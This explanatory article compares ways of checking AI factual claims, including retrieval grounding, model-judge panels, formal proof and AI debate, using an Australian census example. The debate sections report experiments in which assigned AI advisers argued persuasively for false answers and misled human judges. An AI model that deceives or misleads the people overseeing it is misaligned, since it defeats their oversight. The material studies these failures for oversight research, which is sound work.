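# Independent checks for factual claims from AI systems: retrieval grounding, formal proof and human adjudication compared

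## What is being checked, and what a verdict can rest on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions fluently, but some of the claims in their answers are false. The wording gives little sign of an error such as a wrong date, so anyone who wants to rely on an answer has to check it against something other than the model's own output.

People check factual claims from AI systems in several ways. In retrieval grounding, a search finds documents, and a person or another model compares the answer with them. In formal proof, someone writes the claim in a formal language so that a program can check every step of an argument for it. In human adjudication, people decide whether the claim is correct. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge. These methods differ widely in cost and in the range of claims they can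 check, but all of them need an exactly stated claim, and their verdicts are only as reliable as what they are based on.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Take an invented answer from an AI system to a question about Australia's population:

> Australia's 2021 census counted 25,422,788 people. That is 8.6% more than in 2016. The census missed a negligible number of people.

A single verdict on the whole answer would blur its sentences together, and one may be true while another is false. The better unit is the standalone factual claim: one statement that a reader can understand and judge true or false without the text around it. The first sentence already comes close. The second does not, because "That" points back to the first. The third needs its census named. Rewritten, the answer contains these claims:

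1. Australia's 2021 census counted 25,422,788 people.
2. Australia's 2021 census counted 8.6% more people than its 2016 census.
3. Australia's 2021 census missed a negligible number of people.

Real answers are longer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test set from 170 language-model answers to questions about misleading social-media posts. A language model split the answers into 1,913 claims, about 11 per answer. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and most of the others were supporting detail. All six models the researchers tested as checkers did worse on the direct answers than on the supporting detail, a difference that an average over all claims would hide.

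### What each census claim needs

A checker can't work out the number 25,422,788 by reasoning and has to look up the reported count. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Population* (2022) gives exactly this figure for people who usually live in Australia, excluding overseas visitors. The first claim is therefore true, though it doesn't say who was counted. Because of that omission, a checker could compare it with the wrong figure. The Bureau's *3.2 Census Post Enumeration Survey estimates of net undercount* (2022) gives 25,417,999 for nearly the same population, because it excludes a few small territories. A checker who used that page and required an exact match would wrongly reject the claim.

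The second claim follows by calculation once the 2016 figure is in hand. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census reveals* (2017) puts it at 23,401,892 usual residents, so the growth is

(25,422,788 − 23,401,892) / 23,401,892 = 2,020,896 / 23,401,892 ≈ 0.086, or 8.6%.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2021 Census snapshot* (2022) gives the same difference and percentage, but a checker with the two counts could calculate both without it. The checker also needs a reason to think the two counts are comparable. The 2017 release contains a second, larger number, 23,717,421, which counts everyone in the country on census night, including visitors. Dividing by that number gives growth of 7.2%, with no arithmetic error. The Bureau computed the 23,401,892 on the same basis as the 2021 count (usual residents, no overseas visitors, small territories included), and the calculation depends on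 this as much as on the figures themselves.

The third claim is harder to check. Shortly after each census, the Australian Bureau of Statistics runs a separate household survey to estimate how many people the census should have counted. Its *2021 Census overcount and undercount* gives a survey estimate of 25,608,022 people against a census count of 25,417,978. The difference, the net undercount, is 190,044 people or 0.7%, the lowest rate on record for an Australian census. The independent panel that reviewed the census called the national rate small.

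"Missed" could also mean everyone left off the census forms, an estimated 1,032,660 people, or 4.0% of the population. The net undercount was much smaller, at 190,044, because the forms also included 314,788 people twice or by mistake, and the Bureau added 527,828 too many people for homes that seemed occupied but had returned no form. For Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, the net undercount was 17.4%. Someone who wants Australia's population to the nearest million can fairly call the national shortfall negligible, but someone dividing health funding among communities cannot. A checker can confirm that the net undercount was 0.7%, but whether that is negligible depends on what the figure is used for. No further document can settle the question, because the claim names neither a measure nor a threshold.

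### Why a claim needs a date

The census claims are easy to judge later because they name their years. "Australia has 24.4 million people" gives no year. It matched the Australian Bureau of Statistics' population estimate for 31 December 2016 but was false by the time of the next census. Niwa and colleagues therefore attach a reference time to every claim and show it to the checker. Without one, they point out, a label holds only for the day the annotator searched, and the checker doesn't know which day that was. The answers to 46% of their 85 questions could change over time, for instance when a company or regulator altered its policy.

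Evidence also changes, even long after the event. On 6 February 2023 the Australian Bureau of Statistics corrected its survey estimate for the Australian Capital Territory from 421,707 to 451,707. A checker using the old copy would have confirmed a number that the current page contradicts. So a careful verdict includes both the time the claim is about and the date of the version of the evidence that the checker used.

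### Verdicts and the two ways of getting them wrong

A check ends in one of three verdicts: supported if the evidence bears out the claim at the stated time, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and not enough information if the evidence does neither. In the last case, the checker abstains. Abstention is common even when a search finds plenty of material. Annotators for Niwa and colleagues had candidate web pages for all but two of the 1,913 claims, yet reached no decision on 559 of the claims (29%). The team put another 175 into a separate class for statements with no truth value, such as opinions. The "negligible" claim would probably fall into that class, or among the abstentions, until somebody supplied a threshold.

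Two kinds of error matter most. A false acceptance is a false claim that a check passes as supported. A false rejection is a true claim that a check fails to accept, whether by refuting it or by abstaining. Studies name these errors differently. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), a study of panels of model judges, counts an accepted falsehood as a "false negative" because the judge failed to notice the error.

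Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 claims, of which 210 are false. That share is realistic for difficult questions, since 21% of the claims that the Japanese annotators could decide were wrong. The checker's results below are invented.

| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 711 | 24 | 55 | 790 |
| False claims | 21 | 147 | 42 | 210 |
| Total | 732 | 171 | 97 | 1,000 |

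The false acceptance rate is 21 out of 210, or 10%. The false rejection rate is 79 (24 plus 55) out of 790, also 10%. To judge how far to trust a claim that has passed, a reader needs the share of accepted claims that are false, which neither rate gives. In the first column, that share is 21 of 732, or 2.9%, compared with 21% before the check. This share depends on how many of the incoming claims are false. If half of 1,000 incoming claims were false, the checker would accept 450 true claims and 50 false ones at the same error rates, so 10% of accepted claims would be false.

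The refuted column looks worse, since 24 of its 171 claims (14%) are true. True claims outnumber false ones, so even a low rate of mistakes on them produces many wrong refutations. A checker that abstained on everything would never accept a false claim but would reject every true one, so a study that reports only one of the two rates gives very little information.

### Anchors

Each of these verdicts ultimately depends for its justification on something outside the checked model, called the anchor. For the first census claim, the anchor is a document, the Bureau's table. A person or a program may read the table, but if someone disputes the verdict, they can check it against the table, and any further dispute is about how the Bureau counted. For the second claim, the anchor is a set of premises (the two counts and their common basis) together with the rules of arithmetic. For the third, it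 is a person's judgement of what counts as negligible.

An anchor supports only the claim it bears on. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a small trusted core can check every step. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) stresses that Lean's approval covers the statement somebody typed in, which may differ from the one the user had in mind. The census example has a similar problem. A program would certify the 7.2% above because the division is right and the only error is the choice of 2016 figure.

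### What makes a check independent

An independent check must rest on something outside the model being checked, and the checker should not make mistakes on the same claims as the model. The first requirement rules out relying on the model's word, including in less obvious forms such as a web page the model wrote.

The census is again an example. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has run a follow-up survey since 1966, and in 2021 it drew a random sample of about 45,000 households and collected information on more than 117,000 people (*Census Post Enumeration Survey*, 2022). The survey collects its own information rather than relying on the census forms, but its errors are less certain to be independent of the census's. People who avoid a census form may well avoid an interviewer too, and the Bureau lists the assumptions in its adjustment for non-response among the possible sources of error.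 If those assumptions fail, both counts miss the same people, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

In terms of probabilities, a false claim gets through with probability

P(model states a falsehood) × P(checker accepts it, given that the model stated it).

The second factor, the false acceptance rate, has to be measured on errors from the model being checked, because a rate measured on other errors does not carry over. A checker that accepts 10% of false claims in general may accept nearly all of this model's false claims if the checker and the model learned the same mistake.

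### Asking the same model again

The easiest check is to ask the model the same question again. This catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next but misses those the model repeats. For every question a model had got wrong, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 more answers with some randomness and picked out the errors that came back with the same meaning all 15 times. As model size increased, the varying errors became much rarer but the repeated ones did not, and at some sizes their number rose slightly. A detector that treats variation between answers as a sign of error did about as well as chance on the repeated errors, or worse.

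Asking a model to judge its earlier answer, instead of answering again, has a related problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on medical image questions without telling them who had produced each answer, and found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after adjusting for each model's general leniency. Starting a new conversation may not help much. In a small experiment with errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no significant difference between a model reviewing in the original conversation and the same model reviewing in a new one. This is weak evidence, because the paper is a single-author preprint and Song had to exclude one run of doubtful origin.

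### Asking a different model

A second company's model does, to some extent, provide a second opinion. Tan and colleagues took questions on which one 14-billion-parameter model made the same error every time, and found that a larger model from another company consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models as solvers and checkers, and checkers accepted wrong answers more readily the more their own answers tended to resemble the solver's.

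But models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give a third. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even with company and architecture held constant. This is compatible with Tan's 9.6%, which includes questions that the second model got right, while Kim's figure counts only those that both got wrong. A second model does catch many errors, but when it also gets the question wrong, its answer tends to match the first model's and so look like confirmation.

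More votes do not repair this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions. A standard formula puts a number on the loss. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they always coincide), their votes carry about as much information as

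n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ at 0.21 for a panel of ten judges built from five small models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. For three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, and the three were worth 1.4. These judges were choosing the better of two responses, which is not the same as checking a fact. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used a task closer to fact-checking, deciding how one sentence bears on another, and found nine judges from seven model families worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes.

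Making a panel of judges more independent does not always make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues mixed weak and strong judges, the panel's worth rose to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Agreement between models can still be good evidence in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, choosing by agreement picked the correct solution out of 12 candidates better than trained checking models did, and attributes this to errors that did not coincide. One likely reason is that an open-ended problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that err often give different ones, whereas judges that err on a yes-or-no question all give the same wrong answer.

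Zhou and Lin took true factual statements, altered a number in each, and asked three small models to judge both versions from memory. A majority of the models accepted 42.7% of the false versions and 58.1% of the true ones. All three accepted 20.1% of the false and 27.3% of the true. Under both rules, a true claim was about 1.4 times as likely to pass as a false one, so unanimous acceptance of these claims was no better evidence of truth than majority acceptance. When the alteration was a swapped name, requiring unanimity roughly doubled the ratio, from 5 to 11.

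Then Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text for each claim. The false acceptances disappeared, and every true claim passed. This was a best case, because each altered claim differed from its reference in one plain detail and nobody had to search for the reference. Still, the reference texts were the only change. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives a similar explanation of how a model can catch its own mistakes. Looking up a source or redoing a calculation for one doubtful claim can turn up evidence that the first attempt left out. A model checking a claim against the Bureau's table can therefore use evidence it may lack when answering from memory.

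## Debate between AI models, and why its verdict rests on the judge

Zhou and Lin's model judges stopped accepting false claims once they had a reference text to check the claims against. In a debate, the judge, who may be a person or a third model, instead gets an opponent's objections. Researchers study debate mainly as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Debate can also check a single claim, with one model arguing that the claim is true and the other that it is false.

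### How a debate runs

Three researchers at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each gives its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner.

One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing mistakes in the other's case. In the paper's example, a judge asks where to go on holiday, and one model answers Alaska and the other Bali. Given only those answers, the judge might pick Bali for the weather. The first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement raises something the judge had overlooked, and the exchange ends when one side has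 no reply left that would change the judge's mind.

Debate relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer has to fit everything else the judge can find out, so an opponent can refute it by showing one place where it doesn't fit. If this is right, a model trained to win debates does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treated this as a question for experiments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, asked whether the assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

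Most experiments since then differ from the proposal in two ways. Irving and colleagues let the models choose their answers, so both could defend the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so one model has to defend a falsehood. In the proposal, the judge also rewards a model that admits ignorance and argues convincingly that nobody could know better, but in the experiments the judge normally has to pick one of two answers.

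### The single adviser

Researchers test whether the opponent matters by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. The experimenters assign the model the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence.

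The comparison favours debate somewhat, because an ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend a falsehood half the time. A fairer test is whether a judge does better after a debate than with no help.

### What debate did for human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured that change in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as bioprinting, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. The researchers recruited English speakers online as judges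 and told them not to look anything up. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence score, then read the debate and chose again.

The study covers 507 human judgements in five experiments, but its central comparison involves only 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). With the single adviser it went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

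The two groups started at different levels, so it helps to look at who changed their minds. Converted into people, the published percentages give these figures:

| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The single adviser was about as good at persuading people away from the truth as towards it, whereas debate mostly moved them towards it. The adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than debate produced.

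Still, 57.6% is a poor score for a choice between two statements. It means 53 right answers out of 92, only seven more than coin-flipping would give on average, and that gap could easily be luck. Pooling judges helped a little. When the researchers grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into threes, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussing the debate with one another made people more confident but didn't change their accuracy. The statements are another weak point, because the researchers wrote them from specialist sources but had no domain experts verify them.

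In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where many people already held firm opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, to assess 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued in both debates and consultancies, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could question it between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who gained about 7 points from debate and lost about 7 from consultancy. Sceptical judges improved under both, and the gap between the two formats was small enough that it could be due to chance.

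The breakdown of the consultancies is the most worrying result for anyone who checks a chatbot's answer by questioning the same chatbot. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of those judges were still right at the end. Advisers arguing for the truth persuaded 74.7% of judges who had started out wrong. But a judge who doesn't know which kind of adviser is speaking can't use these figures to decide whether to trust it.

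### Model judges

Human judges are slow, and any large-scale use of debate would need models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates past several models, which first answered without any help:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
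| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly gained accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's drop just misses the usual .05 significance threshold, so it may be due to chance, though its accuracy also fell under consultancy (84.38% to 76.56%, p = .041). Gemma, a small open model, answered a fair number of the questions correctly before the debates but did no better than chance after them.

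Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had already learned these facts in training, so debate could add little and could unsettle what they knew. To get judges that started out wrong, the team instructed models to hold a false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may just be following instructions. Models are not always worse judges than people. In the COVID-19 study, model judges with no assigned persona were right 69.8% of the time after debate, almost the same as the human judges, and models given personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

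### When the debaters can read something the judge cannot

Earlier experiments had already suggested that the value of debate depends on what the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. After three rounds of debate, human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same conditions. The researchers also made the debaters and advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a separate model rated most convincing. This improved the judges' accuracy in debate but lowered it with a single adviser.

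Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with 128 questions each and models as judges, and debate beat consultancy on all nine. On the reading tasks, where the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, but it didn't beat giving the judge the article. On mathematics, science, logic and the other tasks with no hidden text, debate brought a small gain or none. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

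To address the objection that real assistants aren't told to defend falsehoods, Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser argue for whichever answer it preferred. The judge found it equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge followed wrong choices much less often but sometimes doubted a correct one.

### Why argument alone cannot settle a bare fact

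Suppose two models debate Australia's 2021 census count. One says 25,422,788, the Bureau's figure, and the other says 25,242,788, with two digits swapped. Both say that the number comes from the Bureau's table. The judge has never seen the table. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence,

odds after the debate = odds before × P(this exchange, if the first number is right) / P(this exchange, if the second is right).

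When two models debate which of two figures is correct, either can write "the Bureau's table gives this figure" equally fluently. If the judge can't check the table, that sentence is about as likely to support the wrong figure as the right one, so it gives the judge almost no reason to favor either. Longer arguments don't help if the other side can match them. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the result is never revealed.

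In practice the fraction may be somewhat above 1, because present models tend to argue better for true answers. Khan and colleagues found this on their stories, and the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. But a check that relies on this advantage relies on the behavior of the models being checked, and the same researchers doubted whether debate would suit models that set out to deceive. If both debaters are copies of one model that has learned a wrong census figure, the one assigned the true figure may have nothing to support it with.

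One of the published debates suggests how Carro and colleagues' human judges improved with no document to consult. In a debate on supersonic flight, the model defending the truth named Concorde, the British-French airliner, and said that its commercial service began in 1976 and that the American ban came in 1973. The opposing model replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Anyone who has heard of Concorde can settle this once reminded of it, but anyone else is left with two confident accounts. If most of the gain came about this way, the verdicts rested on the judges' own knowledge, and debate helped them use it better.

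Debate can help a judge a lot when the dispute concerns reasoning. If one debater puts the growth between the censuses at 8.6% and the other at 7.2%, a judge who checked only the arithmetic could not choose between them, but the first debater can point out that the 7.2% uses the wrong 2016 count. The judge then knows which premise to examine, but still needs the Bureau's release to confirm it. If the dispute is over whether the census missed a negligible number of people, the debaters could compare the national undercount with the much larger one for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and a judge who knows what the figure is for could then decide.

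### Narrowing a question until the judge can check it

Defenders of debate have a good reply to all this, which is that the judge never has to settle the whole question. The debaters can keep narrowing the dispute until what remains is small enough to check, or, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it, debate "eventually zooms in on an easily-verifiable claim". Irving and colleagues' example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The opponent makes it divide the claim again and again:

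- The model says 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The opponent disputes the 3.
- The model says 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16. The opponent disputes the 2.
- The model says 1 from 13 to 14 and 1 from 15 to 16. The opponent disputes the last.
- The model has to name 15 or 16 as prime, and picks 15. The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, and the opponent wins.

At each step the two parts must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is wrong, at least one part is also wrong and the opponent can pick it. For a count of the primes up to about a million, 20 halvings are enough to reduce the dispute to a single number. The judge does a few additions and tests that number. In the idealised theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. A judge who checks one proposed solution can handle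 only the class NP, which is believed to be much smaller.

With primes, the last question is one the judge can answer by calculation, but a dispute over a census figure doesn't reduce to a calculation. About 25 halvings would take a dispute over 25.4 million people down to one person, and the judge would then need that person's census record. A sensible debate would instead narrow towards a document, until one debater points to a cell in the Bureau's table. Checking the claim is then much less work, but the verdict depends on the table.

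Irving and colleagues note that debate works perfectly when the considerations combine by something like addition, and may fail when a judge has to weigh many pieces of weak evidence together. Judges also make errors at the last step, and later theory allows for this in different ways. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), human raters settle the questions that the debaters leave open, and the aim is to need as few human judgments as possible. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of two error rates, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Both rates have to be measured for the particular use.

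### Debaters who quote from a text

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program checked quotations for the judges by comparing them with the story and marking those that matched as verified. The judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A fabricated quotation can then no longer pass for a real one, so a relevant quotation can move the odds in the formula above a long way.

This combines debate with retrieval grounding, since the debaters' arguments are anchored in a document and they find the relevant passages in it. Khan and colleagues considered verified evidence essential because, without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up an alternative story in which it was right. The first debate experiment had a similar safeguard. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw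 only six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

Verified evidence also seems to make a judge's confidence more useful. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgements made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. In Carro and colleagues' debates, which had no text to quote from, accuracy reached only 74% with the same cut-off.

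The tool confirms that a quotation appears in the source text. It doesn't check whether the quotation answers the question, whether the next sentence retracts it, or whether the source is right. In Khan and colleagues' study, when human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, mostly by choosing poor quotations. In the census debate, one side could quote the Bureau's slightly lower count, which excludes the small territories, and the tool would mark the quotation as verified. The other side would then have to notice the difference in coverage and explain it to the judge.

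## Retrieval grounding: from a claim to evidence to a verdict

The debaters chose the quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates, but in retrieval grounding a search program picks the passages, and the judge is usually another language model. If the right passage reaches the judge and the judge reads it correctly, the verdict is based on the documents, which may themselves be wrong.

Most systems split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, write and run a search query, select a few passages and ask the judge for a verdict, in that order. Some then apply a set of rules to the verdict before reporting it. An error at any step can make the verdict wrong, and the verdict doesn't show which step failed.

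### From an answer to a claim

Suppose an AI system writes, "Australia's 2021 census counted 25,422,788 people, which is 8.6% more than in 2016." A checker first has to turn this sentence into claims. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have a language model do this in four steps:

1. Decide whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or contradict. This one does.
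2. Rewrite it to stand alone, using the user's question and the two sentences on either side. "Which" becomes the 2021 count, and "in 2016" becomes "in the 2016 census".
3. Note any relation between the parts that the claims must preserve. Here, the 8.6% compares two censuses.
4. Write the claims. The 2021 census counted 25,422,788 people, and it counted 8.6% more people than the 2016 census.

If nothing nearby explains a pronoun, the model reports that it can't rewrite the sentence, which is better than guessing.

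It is harder to say how small the claims should be. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares ways of splitting a similar sentence, about the population of France in 2026 without its overseas departments. RefChecker, an older system, writes every fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Applied to the census, this could give "Australia, has population, 25,422,788", which omits both the year and the census. VeriScore keeps such details inside one sentence, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim fail even if the number is right. *TriQua* keeps the three-part core and attaches each detail as a separate label, such as "time: 2021", so the judge can reject the year without rejecting the number.

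### Searching for passages

The simplest method is to search with the claim itself, but some systems use a language model to write one or more queries for each claim. Keyword search and embedding search are both common. Keyword search ranks passages by how well their words match the query, adjusted for passage length. Embedding search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and ranks passages by how close their lists are to the query's.

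Keyword search suits the census claim because the Bureau's table contains the exact figure. Embedding search can find a page that uses "usual residents" where the claim uses "people". If the AI system had swapped two digits and written 25,242,788, the number would match nothing in the table, and keyword search would depend on the remaining words.

To merge the two rankings, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use reciprocal-rank fusion. Each passage d gets the score

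score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + r(d)),

where r(d) is the passage's position in a ranking and the sum runs over the rankings that contain it. They count positions from zero, while the usual version counts from one. Suppose the two searches return these passages for the census claim (the positions are invented):

| Passage | Keyword position | Embedding position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bureau's population table | 0 | 3 | 1/60 + 1/63 = 0.0325 |
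| A news report on the census | 5 | 0 | 1/65 + 1/60 = 0.0321 |
| A page on the 2016 census | 1 | not found | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The formula uses only positions, so the two kinds of search score don't need a common scale. Because of the constant 60, first place counts only slightly more than tenth (1/60 against 1/69), and a passage that both searches find usually ranks above one that comes first in only one list.

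### Selecting passages and judging the claim

A judge can't read everything a search returns. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, each search returns at most 40 candidates. A second model, called a reranker, reads the claim together with each candidate and scores the match. The judge then gets at most eight passages, totaling no more than 16,000 characters.

For the census claim, the Bureau's page that excludes the small territories also looks relevant. If selection keeps only that page, the judge may refute a true claim. If it keeps the main table as well, the judge has to work out why the two totals, 25,417,999 and 25,422,788, differ.

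The judge in this system returns more than a verdict. It also marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence score, estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers, and writes a short explanation. A program then applies four rules:

- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of supported needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the claim.
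- If the judge marked passages in opposite directions, it must declare the evidence conflicting, and it may do so only in that case.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced" and the verdict is decisive, a second model call checks that the passages establish who said what, and when.

A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". If the judge labels the census claim supported but marks the 25,417,999 page as refuting it, the third rule turns a correct verdict into an abstention. A judge that accounted for the difference in territory would mark that page as neither supporting nor refuting the claim, and the verdict would stand.

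When passages disagree, a checker can weigh them instead of abstaining. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) starts each claim at even odds and combines the probabilities that a model assigns to each relation between a passage and the claim. In the paper's example, one passage supports the claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The weight is about 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "true" and about 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "false", so the claim is true with probability 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. The full calculation, which allows a 1% chance that each passage is itself wrong, gives 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the figure to 0.59. This method works for passages that really disagree. The two census pages don't disagree, because they count slightly different populations, so if the model labels them as contradictory, the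 calculation uses a wrong input.

### Scoring a whole answer

Once every claim has a verdict, a checker can score the whole answer. Min and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a text into very small facts and looks each one up in a trusted source such as Wikipedia. If an answer contains n claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is

precision = S / n.

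They tested the method on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, and human annotators found about 62% of the facts supported. In the three-sentence census answer, two of the three claims would pass, for a precision of 2/3. The evidence leaves open the third claim, about a "negligible" number of missed people, but the formula counts it against the answer just as it would a wrong figure.

Precision also rewards saying little, since an answer with one safe claim scores 1. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searches Google, up to five times per claim, and adds a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. Someone chooses a number K of supported claims that a good answer should contain, and then

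recall at K = min(S / K, 1),

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K).

With K = 10, an answer with two claims, both supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. An answer with 12 claims, nine of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9, so its F1 is 0.82. Liu and colleagues use precision instead of F1 because the choice of K is a judgement.

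### What replaced FActScore and SAFE

Both methods search separately for each small claim, so checking an answer with 30 claims about one census means retrieving the same few pages 30 times. Two later systems reduce this repetition. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, leaves out opinions, and keeps details of time and place inside each claim. VeriFastScore (2025) first collects evidence for each sentence of the answer, then uses one trained model to extract and judge the claims together.

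In both systems the designers still fix the order of the steps. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to choose the steps itself. The model groups claims that concern the same thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident in every claim in a group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short summary of the results, and reuses the summary for the group's other claims. For training, Claude Opus 4.8 produced example runs with access to the claims' correct labels, and the team kept 1,447 runs after checks.

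The team compared the systems on two test sets, the first drawn from VeriFastScore's own data and the second labelled by people. The table gives each method's false acceptance rate on both. Macro-F1 combines errors on supported and unsupported claims into one score, weighting both classes equally.

| Method | Searches per answer | False acceptance, first set | False acceptance, second set | Macro-F1, second set |
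|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 50.3% | 60.9 |
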